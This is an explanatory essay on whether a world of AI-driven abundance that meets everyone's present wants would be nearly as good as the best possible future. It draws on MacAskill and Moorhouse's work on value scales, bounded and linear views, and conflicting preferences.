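# Would satisfying everyone's present preferences bring about a near-best future?

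## The claim that meeting everyone's present wants is nearly enough

If AI comes to do nearly all the work that people do now, goods and services could become so cheap that everyone could have whatever they currently want: a good home, excellent medicine, travel, time with the people they love. Some people think such a world would be about as good as a world can get. Others think it would be a wonderful place to live but far short of what humanity could have achieved.

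In *Better Futures* (2025), a series of essays on the long-run future, the philosopher William MacAskill explains why it matters in practice whether humanity is likely to reach a near-best future. He counts a future as near-best if it is worth more than nine-tenths of the best that humanity could realistically reach. If humanity is very likely to reach such a future so long as it survives, people who care about the long run should put most of their effort into preventing extinction and similar disasters. If survival usually leads to something much worse than the best, improving the futures in which humanity survives could matter as much, or more.

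The optimistic claim is that satisfying everyone's present preferences would bring about a near-best future. Present preferences are what people want now, before they learn more, experience more or think harder about what they want.

### The argument, step by step

The case for the claim goes roughly like this:

1. Most of what people want, they want for themselves and the people close to them.
2. Wants of this kind level off, so that each extra unit of goods adds less than the one before.
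3. Advanced AI will make goods abundant.
4. Society will therefore be able to meet nearly every want, for everyone.
5. Once people have what they want, little remains to gain, so the world is close to the best it could be.

The claim that most wants are personal is hard to dispute, though the evidence for it here is informal. In *Why might the future be good?* (2013), the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano wrote that most people's preferences seem to concern what happens to them in the near term. He offered this as an impression, but it fits what most people spend their money on and worry about.

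Economists call the levelling-off of wants diminishing marginal utility. A second house adds less to a life than the first did, and a fifth adds little. MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, a Forethought researcher who co-wrote two essays in *Better Futures*, accept this as a description of typical self-interested wants. But the argument needs more than diminishing returns. If wellbeing rises with the logarithm of income, as economists often assume, every doubling of income adds the same amount. Going from a million to a billion times today's income would then add as much as going from today's income to a thousand times that, so there would always be a great deal left to gain.

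The optimist's claim requires an upper limit on how much goods can benefit a person. Suppose the benefit is 1 − 1/x, where x is a person's consumption as a multiple of some bare minimum, and 1 is the most that goods could ever do for that person. Ten times the minimum gives 0.9, a hundred times gives 0.99, and a million times gives 0.999999. The formula is only an illustration, but there is some reason to think that present preferences behave more like this than like a logarithm, which has no upper limit. A person has a limited number of wants at any one time, and many of them are for something definite.

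Some wants may never level off. Moorhouse and MacAskill point out that a person could coherently want 2,000 years of bliss twice as much as 1,000 years, or want to own more and more galaxies as a collector wants more stamps. No amount of wealth would fully satisfy such wants. They seem rare today, perhaps partly because nobody can act on them.

Moorhouse and MacAskill reject the optimistic conclusion, but they still expect the people who decide how society goes to become millions or even billions of times richer than people are now. The best-known public forecast of abundance is Elon Musk's. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Elon Musk's vision of a post-money future got mocked*, reports Musk's prediction that money will be irrelevant by 2036 because AI and robots will produce more goods and services than anyone could consume. The investor Vinod Khosla replied that this would happen "only if the politics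 permits this great abundance."

Khosla worries about who gets a share, and AI company leaders have offered various answers. Knight (2026), in *Basic Income is proposed by several AI leaders*, quotes Dario Amodei of Anthropic on long-term income support, which governments could fund by taxing the relevant companies or capital gains. Sam Altman of OpenAI prefers to give citizens an ownership stake in the wealth that AI produces. None of this is settled, and unequal sharing could easily spoil the future by itself. The optimistic argument assumes that the sharing goes well. This assumption is generous but useful to grant, because if abundance falls short even when everyone has a full share, something other than distribution is the problem.

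The argument depends mostly on its last step, which goes from "people have what they want" to "the world is nearly as good as possible". That step works only if the value of a future depends on little besides how well the people living in it get what they want.

### Easygoing liberalism

Moorhouse and MacAskill call the moral outlook that supplies this missing premise "easygoing liberalism", and they describe it in order to test it. Someone with this outlook cares that people get to live the lives they want, and is not too bothered about what they choose. On this view, material abundance and individual freedoms are "basically sufficient for a mostly-great future." A mostly-great future achieves more than half the value of the best one, so this claim is weaker than the one about near-best futures.

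To present the outlook at its strongest, they describe a future they call common-sense utopia. A hundred billion people are alive at any time, on Earth or beyond it if they choose, and all of them are wonderfully happy. People may do almost anything that does not harm others, and they can choose among many groups and cultures. Science advances without endangering anyone, and bargaining has replaced war. Earth is a natural paradise again. Animals and non-biological beings suffer very little.

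It is hard to read that description and feel that most of the value is missing, and Moorhouse and MacAskill say that the opposing view does not seem intuitively obvious to them. Pointing out how bad the world is today does not help the pessimist's case either. They compare the present world to a person with severe chronic pain whose work, friendships and sense of purpose are otherwise fine. If doctors find a cure, that person's quality of life can go from poor to nearly ideal. Abundance might improve the world in the same way by ending poverty, disease and drudgery.

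Their reply is partly psychological. People tend to think life would be almost perfect if they had some particular thing just within reach, then notice what else is lacking once they have it. A whole society could make the same mistake about the future, judging a world to be nearly ideal because it is the best one it can easily picture. This is a fair reason to distrust the feeling that utopia is close, but it does not show that the feeling is wrong, since some things people long for do turn out to be most of what they needed.

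### Two stories about why the future might be good

Christiano had earlier noticed that hopeful people were telling two quite different stories. In one, people want the best for themselves and bargain with each other, and the result is a world that is good to live in. In the other, some people have altruistic values and use their influence to make the world good.

The optimistic argument is a version of the bargaining story, in which nobody has to aim at a good world. Moorhouse and MacAskill discuss a precedent: hardly anyone in history set out to make humanity as a whole richer, yet humanity became vastly richer because trade usually leaves both sides better off. But they question whether value works like wealth. People can own wealth, and its usefulness is obvious to whoever holds it. Some kinds of value may be good for nobody in particular, and others, such as the happiness of people who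 do not yet exist, benefit no one who can take part in the bargaining.

Christiano suspects that altruists would account for most of the value of the future even if they controlled only 1% of its resources. One reason is that self-interested people will make a world that is pleasant for themselves but have little incentive to create as many new people as they could. The other is that bargaining among self-interested parties might leave most resources supporting automation that experiences nothing, or minds that crave survival and feel no joy.

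Christiano says his estimate depends on his values. He thinks a world with twice as many happy people is twice as good, and a reader who disagrees will think better of the bargaining story than he does. His worry about joyless minds is harder to dismiss because it does not depend on how one values population size. He was still hopeful about the future, because he expected people who care about the distant future to save, plan and gain influence until near-term personal wants mattered little.

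### The satisfied world

A hypothetical "satisfied world" makes the optimistic claim easier to examine. In it, ten billion people live in our solar system, and AI easily meets every present want that does not conflict with someone else's. Nobody uses the rest of the reachable universe.

The condition about conflict matters because abundance cannot give everyone everything. Two people who each want to be the most famous person alive cannot both succeed. *Mapping Positive Visions of Post-AGI Futures*, a survey of hopeful forecasts on the Effective Altruism Forum, makes this point about status goods in general and adds the case of two groups that claim the same holy site. According to the survey, abundance makes cooperation attractive only if people's wants level off and they care more about what they have than about having more than others. The satisfied world leaves out conflicting wants.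 It also leaves out the wish of a few people today to fill distant galaxies with happy lives, which would take a lot of resources and isn't about their own lives. Whether they could get their way by bargaining with everyone else is a separate question.

Apart from having a smaller population, the satisfied world differs from common-sense utopia in how its good features come about. Moorhouse and MacAskill stipulate the good features of common-sense utopia, whereas the satisfied world has a good feature only if people want it or if it is a side effect of something else they want. For example, farm animals hardly suffer in common-sense utopia, by definition. In the satisfied world they stop suffering if enough people care, or if people switch to animal-free meat because it tastes better, but someone who insists on meat from a slaughtered pig can presumably have it. Likewise, people in the satisfied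 world are wonderfully happy only if getting what they want makes them so. Common-sense utopia is therefore easier for the optimist to defend, and most objections that succeed against it will also succeed against the satisfied world.

### What it is for a life to go well

Whether people in the satisfied world have good lives depends on what a good life is. Moral philosophers have three main accounts. According to hedonism, a person's wellbeing consists of positive and negative conscious experiences, such as pleasure and pain. According to preference-satisfactionism, it consists of getting what one wants. According to the objective list view, some things, such as knowledge, friendship and the appreciation of beauty, are also good for a person in their own right.

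At present it rarely matters which of these three accounts is correct, because money, education and health help people to feel better, get what they want and acquire the goods on the list. Moorhouse and MacAskill regard this agreement as an accident of current conditions. A civilisation with very advanced technology could produce beings in permanent bliss who know nothing and have no friends, or beings whose every preference is satisfied but who have few good experiences. The best world would then be very different under each account.

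The optimistic argument fits best with preference-satisfactionism. Under hedonism, it depends on whether people want what would bring them the most pleasure, and many would decline to become something like a machine for pleasant experiences. Under an objective-list theory, it depends on whether people want knowledge and friendship enough to keep choosing them when easier amusements are free.

Philosophers disagree about which preferences count, even within preference-satisfactionism. A woman may want to move abroad to be near a friend, not knowing that the friend has already left. Her present preference is to move, but her idealised preference, meaning what she would want after some specified improvement such as full information or long reflection, is to stay. This improvement is small and she would be grateful for it, but larger ones raise harder questions. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky,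 quoted in *Mapping Positive Visions of Post-AGI Futures*, proposed that AI should act on what people would wish "if we knew more, thought faster" and had become more like the people they hoped to be. Moorhouse and MacAskill give the example of someone buying a birthday present who suspects that, after countless years of ethical reflection, they could no longer justify favouring their own partner over a stranger. Most people would buy the present anyway, and a world that satisfied everyone's present preferences would serve that want.

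### The objection

A world could give its inhabitants everything they ask for and still miss most of what was possible, without anyone in it noticing. Moorhouse and MacAskill list many ways this could happen. People might not want more happy lives than already exist, although a civilisation that filled a galaxy with good lives might be worth billions of times as much as one that never left the solar system. They might own digital minds as they now own software, and leave them much worse off than they could have been. They might build their whole civilisation around pleasure when other things matter more, or around other things when pleasure matters more. These failures might draw no complaints, because people who never exist cannot protest and digital servants could be designed never to. MacAskill estimates that the future, if humanity survives, will on average be worth 5–10% of what it might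 have been. In *Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse*, however, Moorhouse warns against thinking of a future worth a tiny fraction of the best as barren, because its joy and freedom would be real and could far exceed all the good that people have enjoyed so far.

Several questions decide whether the objection succeeds against the satisfied world:

- How should one measure a future against the best possible one?
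- What would it cost to meet everyone's present wants, and how much would remain unused?
- Do people benefit from getting what they want?
- Did the systems that satisfy people's wants also shape those wants?
- Does creating new beings who flourish make the world better, or only making existing people better off?
- Are there valuable things that nobody alive now wants?
- Would people come to better aims if they had the time and help to reflect?
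- How did people's values change when their societies grew rich in the past?
- Could trade, markets and voting put the surplus to good use, even if most people take no interest in it?

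## Set the scale: how a future is measured against the best possible

To judge whether the satisfied world comes close to the best possible future, we need a way to measure how far apart two futures are. Money doesn't help, and using a happiness score would mean assuming that only happiness matters, which some people reject. Forethought's *No Easy Eutopia* (2025), by Moorhouse and MacAskill, uses gambles to measure the distance.

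### The gamble method

Suppose humanity could choose between the satisfied world for certain and a lottery that brings the best feasible future with probability p and extinction otherwise. The lottery probably looks better if p is 0.999, but it looks reckless if p is 0.001. Somewhere in between, the two options are equally good, and the p at that point is the value of the satisfied world. Someone who finds the satisfied world as good as a coin flip between the best feasible future and extinction values it at 0.5. The best feasible future gets 1, extinction gets 0, and a future worse than extinction gets a negative number.

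A best feasible future sets the top of the scale, at 1. It is any future at least as good as the one at the 99.99th percentile when a very well-informed observer ranks the ways things could go, weighted by probability, from worst to best. A few very lucky futures could therefore score above 1. The bottom is extinction, meaning that the human population falls to zero and nothing of moral value takes its place. In the comments on *How hard to achieve is eutopia?*, the authors' own summary of the essay, a reader called OscarD pointed out that a population could also reach zero after a billion pleasant years, which would be worth a great deal. The authors agreed that they should have written "near-term extinction".

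The cut-offs for mostly-great and near-best futures, 0.5 and 0.9 on this scale, have no special significance, since moving from 0.1 to 0.2 adds as much value as moving from 0.45 to 0.55. In terms of gambles, the optimist claims that the satisfied world is better than a lottery with a 90% chance of the best feasible future and a 10% chance of extinction. Put like that, the claim is attractive, because few people would want to swap a world where everyone lives well for a gamble with a one-in-ten risk of losing everything. MacAskill and Moorhouse report that their own intuitions strongly favour a guaranteed common-sense utopia over a 10% chance of the best future, though they come to think these intuitions are mistaken.

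The scale measures how good a prospect is, not whether anyone should choose it. A person could hope that a gamble comes about because its average result is better, and still think it very wrong to take that risk with other people's lives.

### What the scale takes for granted

Each future gets a single number only if judgements about which prospects are better meet four conditions from John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's theory of expected utility. A prospect here is a set of possible outcomes with a probability for each.

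- **Completeness:** of any two prospects, one is better or they are equally good.
- **Transitivity:** if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C.
- **Continuity:** if A is better than B and B is better than C, then some lottery between A and C is exactly as good as B.
- **Independence:** if A is better than B, then a lottery with some chance of A is better than the same lottery with B in A's place.

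Continuity guarantees that such a p exists. Independence implies that a higher p is always better, so there is only one such p. Independence also lets people calculate the value of any lottery by averaging the values of its outcomes, weighted by probability. For instance, a coin flip between extinction and a world worth 0.5 is worth 0.25.

Reasonable people reject some of these conditions. Moorhouse and MacAskill flag completeness as a very substantive assumption. Suppose someone compares the satisfied world with a civilisation of minds quite unlike ours that live in unbroken bliss, and judges neither to be better. The blissful civilisation then improves slightly, and this person still judges neither to be better. They can't have considered the two equally good at first, because the improvement would then have made the blissful civilisation better. For someone like this, the satisfied world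 may be worse than a lottery with p = 0.95, better than one with p = 0.05, and not comparable with most lotteries in between, so there is no answer to whether it scores above 0.9.

Continuity can fail too. Someone might hold that no improvement on a good world justifies any chance of extinction. She would prefer the satisfied world to every lottery with p below 1, so its value would have to be 1. But she also thinks the best feasible future is better, so no number can represent her view. Some people also deny that futures can be ranked by impartial goodness at all.

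Still, a wide range of moral views do fit, including many on which duties and rights matter as well as outcomes. A view is easygoing if it ranks a broad range of likely futures as close to the best, and fussy if it ranks very few that way. Moorhouse and MacAskill suggest counting a view as fussy if mostly-great futures have less than about a 1% chance, supposing that humanity survives and people try no harder than they do today to bring about whatever is best. The test applies to futures like the satisfied world, since its inhabitants get what they want and need not aim at the good as such. How close that world comes to the best on a given view depends mainly on how value grows with resources.

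### If value grows in step with resources

On a linear view, the most value humanity can obtain is proportional to the resources it uses. The total view is the standard example, because twice as many equally good lives contain twice as much wellbeing. Linear views are appealing because they value each region independently of the others, so a flourishing planet contributes the same amount whatever is happening a million light years away.

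The satisfied world scores extremely low on this scale. Moorhouse and MacAskill estimate that the part of the universe humanity could ever affect contains about 20 billion galaxies and 10²² stars. If the satisfied world is as good as a single star system can be, which is a generous assumption, its value is 10⁻²². An ideal society that filled the whole Milky Way would reach only one part in 20 billion. These figures assume that a best feasible future would use most of the stars within reach. If humanity would settle only a thousandth of them even when things went exceptionally well, the satisfied world would be worth 10⁻¹⁹, which is still nowhere near the best.

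A future in which humanity settled every reachable star but used each one only 40% as well as possible would be worth 0.4. Moorhouse and MacAskill expect typical uses of resources to do far worse than that, because they think value per unit of resources has a fat-tailed distribution, with a few uses vastly better than the rest. Their direct evidence concerns human experience. Bertrand Russell wrote that he would often have given up the rest of his life for a few hours of the joy of love, and Dostoevsky said something similar about the bliss that came with his epilepsy. In one survey, over half of respondents rated their most intense experience at least twice as intense as their second most intense.

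This is weak support for a claim about every possible use of a galaxy, and Moorhouse and MacAskill suspect the two writers of exaggerating. Their more general argument is better. There are astronomically many ways to arrange matter, so it would be surprising if a large share of them were at least half as valuable as the best one, particularly if value is the product of several factors that all have to go right.

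The main objection to linear views is that they are fanatical, meaning that tiny chances of enormous value outweigh near-certainties of something very good. Moorhouse and MacAskill compare a guaranteed common-sense utopia in our solar system with a gamble that has a 0.001% chance of a near-best future and otherwise ends in extinction. On a linear view, the utopia is worth about 10⁻²², while the gamble is worth at least 0.00001 × 0.9, or 9 × 10⁻⁶, which is nearly 10¹⁷ times as much. Even with less extreme numbers, a linear view prefers a 10% chance of eleven utopias the size of our solar system to one such utopia for certain, because 0.1 × 11 is more than 1.

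People who hold linear views can reply that they needn't take the gamble. In the *Better Futures* discussion thread, Moorhouse says that the plan with the highest expected value may not be the right plan, and that he has some sympathy with people who find such long shots fanatical. But this reply only addresses whether to take the gamble. It still seems wrong, including to Moorhouse and MacAskill, to think of the gamble as the better prospect.

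### If there is a limit to the value of the whole universe

A natural response is that value levels off. The first flourishing civilisation matters a great deal, and the billionth adds little. On a bounded view, value approaches an upper limit, and a simple formula shows the effect:

v(x) = x/(x + 1)

Here x is the amount of good in the world, measured in star systems' worth of goods, and the formula's value approaches 1 as x grows. One system gives 0.5, nine give 0.9 and ninety-nine give 0.99. This formula, like the earlier one for how much goods benefit one person, is only an illustration.

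What x includes matters a lot. The obvious choice is all the good in the universe, including any beyond humanity's reach. Suppose other civilisations account for B systems' worth of goods. If humanity dies out, the universe is worth B/(B + 1). The satisfied world raises this to (B + 1)/(B + 2), and the best feasible future raises it almost to 1. If B is much smaller than 10²², the satisfied world achieves about 1/(B + 2) of the greatest gain humanity could bring about.

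If humanity is alone, that share is a half. With eight systems' worth of good elsewhere it drops to a tenth, and with a thousand it drops to about a thousandth. If there is vastly more good elsewhere than humanity could ever create, the share is about 10⁻²², the same as on a linear view, because any smooth curve is nearly straight over a short enough stretch and humanity's whole contribution would be a very short stretch.

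Cosmologists generally think that the universe is far larger than the part we can observe, and perhaps infinite. If so, other civilisations very probably exist in huge numbers, and a limit on the universe's total value gives no reason for optimism about reaching a near-best future. Tarsney and Thomas (2024), in *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds*, prove the much more general result that when a large enough population lies beyond the reach of our choices, many views on which value is not a simple sum agree with views on which it is.

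Under average utilitarianism, for example, a world is as good as its average wellbeing. Adding one person with wellbeing w to N people whose average is A changes the average by (w − A)/(N + 1). If N is huge, each further person with wellbeing w changes it by almost the same amount. The view then behaves like a sum in which each life counts for its wellbeing minus a fixed level A.

The calculation also shows an odd consequence of applying the limit to the whole universe. Whether the satisfied world is mostly great or almost worthless depends on how many strangers are flourishing in galaxies its inhabitants will never see. People who think a happy, abundant world is nearly enough surely don't mean that this is true only if nobody else exists.

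### If there is a limit to the difference humanity makes

The optimist can avoid this by applying the formula only to what humanity adds. The satisfied world is then worth 0.5 no matter how many aliens there are, which is the threshold for a mostly great future. Nine star systems of the same quality would reach the threshold for near-best, so on this view a modest future could be close to the best.

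The result depends heavily on how quickly value approaches its limit. A more general formula is x/(x + k), where x is the amount of good and k is the amount that gets humanity halfway to the limit. The satisfied world is worth 0.5 if k is one star system, and about one in a million if k is a million systems. It is near-best only if k is below a ninth of a star system. The optimist would then be claiming that a ninth of a star system's worth of flourishing delivers at least half of all the value humanity could achieve. Some people might accept that, but it is a much more specific claim than "there comes a point where more adds little". Forethought's *The Saturation View* instead derives an upper limit from the variety of possible good experiences, and that limit also blocks fanatical gambles.

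Greaves, MacAskill and colleagues (2022) argue in *On the desire to make a difference* that anyone who purely wants the world to be good must respect stochastic dominance. One option stochastically dominates another if it gives at least as high a chance of reaching each level of goodness, and a higher chance of reaching at least one.

We can adapt their example to humanity. A fair coin determines whether the rest of the universe contains ten units of goods (heads) or none (tails). Under plan A, humanity adds ten units either way. Under plan B, it adds nothing on heads and twenty-one units on tails.

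| | Total on heads | Total on tails | Humanity's part on heads | Humanity's part on tails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan A | 20 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Plan B | 10 | 21 | 0 | 21 |

Both plans give an even chance that the universe ends up with ten units. Otherwise it ends up with 20 under plan A and 21 under plan B, so plan B is better for the universe. But if we apply the formula only to humanity's part, plan A is worth 10/11, or 0.91, and plan B is worth half of 21/22, or 0.48. Plan B could never be worth more than 0.5, even if the 21 were a billion.

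Several agents who all think this way can also defeat their own purposes. Greaves and colleagues imagine two altruists, each choosing between a safe project that saves two lives but does some harm and a risky one that saves either four lives or none, with equal probability. If both choose the risky project, exactly one succeeds. Suppose the harm is as bad as losing one life, and apply the formula to the net number of lives each altruist saves. The safe project is worth v(1) = 0.5, and the risky one is worth half of v(4), which is 0.4. Both therefore choose the safe project and save a net total of two lives, when they could have been certain of saving four.

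Defenders of difference-making views have tried to repair them. One idea in *Better difference-making views* is to sort each option's possible outcomes from worst to best before comparing options, so that it no longer matters which outcome goes with heads and which with tails. In the coin example, doing nothing leaves 0 or 10, plan A leaves 10 or 20 and plan B leaves 10 or 21. If we compare each plan with doing nothing, worst with worst and best with best, plan A adds 10 and 10 while plan B adds 10 and 11, so plan B correctly ranks higher. Another idea is to stop treating inaction as the baseline. Most versions of this make the comparison between two options depend on whether a third is available, which would leave the gamble method without a stable score.

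Stochastic dominance may also help people who hold linear views. In *Exceeding Expectations*, Tarsney (2018) suggests replacing expected value with it as a general decision rule. He shows that under certain conditions, given enough background uncertainty about how good one's options are, the rule keeps most of the plausible results of expected-value reasoning and avoids most of its problems with extreme, unlikely payoffs. However, it leaves some pairs of prospects unranked, so someone who used it alone to compare futures could not score all of them with a single p.

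### Adding up goods and bads

Any large civilisation will probably contain some suffering, so a bounded view needs a rule for combining goods and bads. For symmetry, let b star systems' worth of bads count for −b/(b + 1). Separate addition scores the goods and the bads separately, then adds the two scores. Joint addition subtracts the bads from the goods, then applies the formula to the difference.

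Suppose humanity can produce either ten units of goods with one unit of bads, or five units of goods and nothing bad. Under joint addition the mixed option wins, with v(9) = 0.9 against v(5) = 0.83. Under separate addition it is worth only 0.91 − 0.5 = 0.41 and loses easily. At the scale of the whole reachable universe, the two rules come apart completely:

| Future | Linear view | Bounded, separate addition | Bounded, joint addition |
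|---|---|---|---|
| One good system (the satisfied world) | 10⁻²² | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 10²² systems, all good but one | about 1 | 0.5 | about 1 |
| 10²² systems, half good and half bad | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| The same, but with ten more good systems than bad | 10⁻²¹ | about 0 | 0.91 |

Under separate addition, a single bad system halves the value of an otherwise perfect universe. The goods have almost reached their limit of 1, but the bads are still at the steep start of their own curve, so the first bad system subtracts 0.5. A mostly-great future then requires humanity to get things right to within about one part in 10²². The same fraction of the world's wealth, which Moorhouse and MacAskill put at $400 trillion, would be about four millionths of a cent.

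On this view, growth can make a mostly good civilisation worse. Suppose a civilisation produces one unit of bads for every hundred units of goods. Its value is about 0.49 at one star system, peaks at 0.82 at ten, returns to 0.49 at a hundred, and then falls towards zero. People who add up goods and bads separately should therefore want it to stop at ten systems, even though almost everything it builds is good. If bads have no limit and each one counts in full, one bad system makes a universe of good ones no better than extinction.

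Moorhouse and MacAskill nevertheless find separate addition the more natural approach. On this view, great happiness elsewhere does not make suffering any less terrible. In the comments on their summary, OscarD argued that separate addition is quite implausible because it is hard to say what the units are. A happy life with some grief in it counts as a good if the unit is a whole life, but the grief counts among the bads if the unit is a moment. A view so sensitive to bads needs to specify the unit, because even a world that satisfied everyone's present preferences would contain many moments of grief.

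Putting a floor under the bads has a worse consequence. Under separate addition, a world with 999 systems' worth of bads is worth −0.999. The floor is −1, so further suffering, however vast, can subtract only another 0.001. Adding a hundredth of a system's worth of goods gains nearly 0.01. Anyone who adds this way would therefore have to accept unlimited extra misery in exchange for a small amount of happiness.

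Joint addition supports more optimism. A civilisation can make many mistakes and still be mostly great, provided that goods outweigh bads by a few systems' worth. The main objection is that a tiny change should not make as much difference as it does in the last row of the table, which Moorhouse and MacAskill call scale-tipping. When good and bad balance exactly across the universe, the result is as bad as extinction, but turning five bad systems out of 10²² into good ones makes it near-best.

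OscarD proposed avoiding this by multiplying individuals' average welfare by a bounded function of how many there are. In the balanced universe, the average is close to zero and switching five systems barely changes it, so the switch doesn't tip the scale. A universe with a single bad system keeps an average of almost 1 and remains near-best, and the satisfied world can still be worth 0.5. MacAskill agreed that this avoids scale-tipping and said that the philosopher Yew-Kwang Ng had originally proposed this kind of view. But the limit still has to apply to the difference humanity makes, so the problem with stochastic dominance returns. The value of one region also depends on what the others contain.

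MacAskill's other worry applies to joint addition generally. If goods have a limit and bads have none, the worst futures are much worse than the best ones are good. In one illustration, the worst feasible future is worth −10,000. A chance of about one in 20,000 of that future would cancel out the value of an otherwise certain satisfied world worth 0.5, and extinction would start to look safer. Strangely, the most easygoing of these views is also unusually likely to favour extinction.

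Moorhouse and MacAskill conclude that easygoing views are rather implausible and cover only a narrow range of the possibilities. They are right about the narrowness, since a view is easygoing only if its limit on value is low and applies to humanity's own contribution, and if bads don't count separately. How implausible these views are depends on the alternatives. A linear view avoids scale-tipping and respects stochastic dominance, but it ranks a 0.001% chance of a vast future far above a guaranteed utopia, and many people would rather accept a little scale-tipping than that ranking.

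### Reading the scores

Even if the satisfied world is worth only 10⁻²² on a linear view, it need not be bleak. Moorhouse warned against picturing it that way, and he blames the mistake on a "missing mood" in how he and MacAskill frame the question. He notes that even our own world with all its harm and pain removed might achieve only a tiny fraction of what a great future could. The score compares a future only with the best one, so it doesn't measure how that future compares with the present or what it is like to live there.

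A future's score can also change when only our estimate of the best possible future changes. Around the 1920s, according to Moorhouse and MacAskill, cosmologists began to realise that the reachable universe was more than a billion times larger than they had thought. On a linear view, this cut the score of any future confined to the solar system to less than a billionth of what it had been, without making anyone worse off.

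The same discovery causes trouble for anyone who is unsure which moral view is correct and wants to average the scores. In *No Easy Eutopia*, Moorhouse and MacAskill imagine someone who gives equal credence to three views. Common-sense utopia is worth 0.0001 on an unbounded view and 0.8 on each of two bounded ones, so the average is about 0.533. Concluding that the utopia is about as good as a 53% chance of the best feasible future assumes that the gap between extinction and the best future is equally large on all three views. The only basis for that assumption is that each view's scale sets the gap to 1. Learning that the universe is a billion times bigger would then cut the unbounded view's weight to a billionth of what it was, which seems absurd. Replying to a comment by the researcher Carl Shulman, MacAskill called this way of comparing theories a big mistake that looks natural only because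 of the notation.

The choice affects more than bookkeeping. Moorhouse and MacAskill compare two strategies:

| Strategy | Best future | Common-sense utopia | Extinction | Dystopia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 5% | 90% | 5% | 0% |
| Ambitious | 70% | 0% | 20% | 10% |

Suppose dystopia means the worst feasible future, worth −1 on two of the views and −10,000 on the third. Simple averaging then gives the cautious strategy about 0.53 and the ambitious one about −333. Adjusting each view so that its scores vary by the same amount across possible outcomes leaves the cautious strategy only slightly ahead. Moorhouse and MacAskill also try matching the views in pairs, by asking which goods or bads both views in a pair would weigh equally. On that method the ambitious strategy is far better, because the unbounded view ends up with the most at stake. Someone torn between these views could therefore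 rank a near-certain utopia far above or far below a gamble on the best future, depending only on how they compare the views.

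## Work out what present wants would cost and what would be left unused

To estimate how much of the universe the satisfied world would use, we first have to decide which wants to count. A person might want a warm house, a cure for a friend's illness, an end to gambling in their town and the best garden in the street. Cheap goods can provide the house and the cure, but they can't end gambling while others there like to gamble, and only one household can have the best garden.

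When people want good things for others who already have what they want, satisfying that wish takes almost no extra resources. The exception is when the two sides disagree about what is good. A father who wants his daughter to become a doctor may be thinking only of her, but if she wants to be a painter instead, one of them won't get their wish.

### Wants that abundance cannot meet together

The economist Fred Hirsch used the term "positional goods" for things that lose value to one person as others get them, such as a place at the most admired university. However rich the world gets, only 100 million of ten billion people can be among the most famous 1%. People can ease the problem by caring about different contests, since a world with millions of choirs, chess clubs and gardening societies has room for millions of local champions. But this doesn't help someone who wants to outrank everybody.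 The economist Robert Frank has argued that competition for rank can also be expensive. If every family builds a bigger house to stay ahead of its neighbours, they all spend more and their ranking stays the same.

Other wants conflict because they are about how other people live. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin called these "external preferences". He objected to counting them in public decisions because a person's share would then depend partly on how much others approved of them. Such wants are common. The University of Southern California's Dornsife college describes a cross-national study which found that moral disapproval of great fortunes is more common where incomes are higher and more evenly spread, as in Ireland and Switzerland. If some of the people who disapprove want there to be no billionaires, their want conflicts with that of people who want to become billionaires. A devout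 person may care more about everyone coming to the true faith than about any possession, but the satisfied world leaves that want out because most other people want to keep their own beliefs.

The economist and philosopher Amartya Sen (1970), in *The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal*, showed that the difficulty can arise with only two people and one book. Prude dislikes pornographic books and Lewd enjoys them. The economics website Econlib sets out how they rank the three possible outcomes:

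| | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prude | Nobody reads it | Prude reads it | Lewd reads it |
| Lewd | Prude reads it | Lewd reads it | Nobody reads it |

Prude would dislike reading the book, but would rather read it himself than let Lewd read it. Lewd would enjoy reading it, but would enjoy making Prude read it even more.

Most people would accept that each man's own ranking should settle what he himself reads, and that if both men prefer one outcome to another, it is better. The choice between Prude reading the book and nobody reading it concerns only Prude, so it is better that nobody reads it. The choice between Lewd reading it and nobody reading it concerns only Lewd, so it is better that Lewd reads it. But both men would rather have Prude read it than Lewd. The ranking is therefore circular, and whichever outcome society picks, another is better by these two principles.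 Giving each man his own copy doesn't help, because the conflict comes from their preferences about who reads the book, not from its price.

The satisfied world avoids the circle by ignoring what each man wants the other to read. Lewd reads the book and Prude doesn't. Each gets his way about his own life, but this is the worst outcome for Prude, and Lewd would also have preferred a different one. *Lewd and Prude* (2009), a post on the academic blog Crooked Timber, quotes a description of the alternative, in which the two men agree that only Prude will read the book. If AI enforced bargains like this, it would satisfy more wants, but Prude would have to read a book he hates and Lewd would miss one he'd enjoy. Ignoring wants about how other people live seems the better rule, though it leaves people who feel strongly about such things less satisfied than the name "satisfied world" suggests.

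### How much people say they want for themselves

The most direct evidence about the cost of personal wants comes from a survey of 7,860 people on six continents, reported in *Evidence from 33 countries challenges the assumption of unlimited wants* (Bain and Bongiorno, 2022). Participants imagined their "absolutely ideal life", realistic or not, and chose how much money they would have in it. They might have named modest sums to avoid the long hours, risk or crime that getting rich can involve, so the researchers had them choose among imaginary lotteries with the same chance of winning (Bain, 2022, *How much money do people want to achieve their ideal life?*). The prizes rose tenfold at each step from $10,000 to $100 billion. The top prize would have made the winner the richest person in the world at the time.

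In 86% of the countries, most people chose $10 million or less. In India and Russia, most chose $1 million or less. The share of people who chose the top prize ranged from 8% to 39% across countries. CORDIS, the European Commission's research news service, reports that the sums are meant to cover a whole lifetime and that most Americans wanted at least €95 million.

Giving $10 million to each of ten billion people would take $100 quadrillion, about 250 times the world's present wealth of $400 trillion. An increase of that size is far smaller than the millionfold gains that Moorhouse and MacAskill expect for society's decision-makers.

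If the minority who chose the top prize were a fifth of the population and each received $100 billion, they would need about 500,000 times today's wealth, or 2,500 times as much as everyone else combined. The solar system could probably still provide this. The Sun gives off roughly 20 trillion times as much energy as people now use, so if wealth grew in step with energy use, meeting these wants would take about one part in forty million of the Sun's output and leave every other star unused.

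These figures are crude, partly because the same sum buys different things when everyone has it. Someone who wins $10 million today can hire a cook and move to a fashionable neighbourhood. If everyone had that much, machines would have to do the cooking, and most people still couldn't live in the most fashionable neighbourhood. Some people may also have chosen $100 billion because it would make them the richest person alive, a position only one person can hold.

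Others may have wanted the money to help people. Those who chose the top prize were more likely to say they would use the money to help others, although they didn't rank helping others any higher among their values. If they meant it, they would want less money in a world where everyone's preferences were satisfied, because fewer people would need help.

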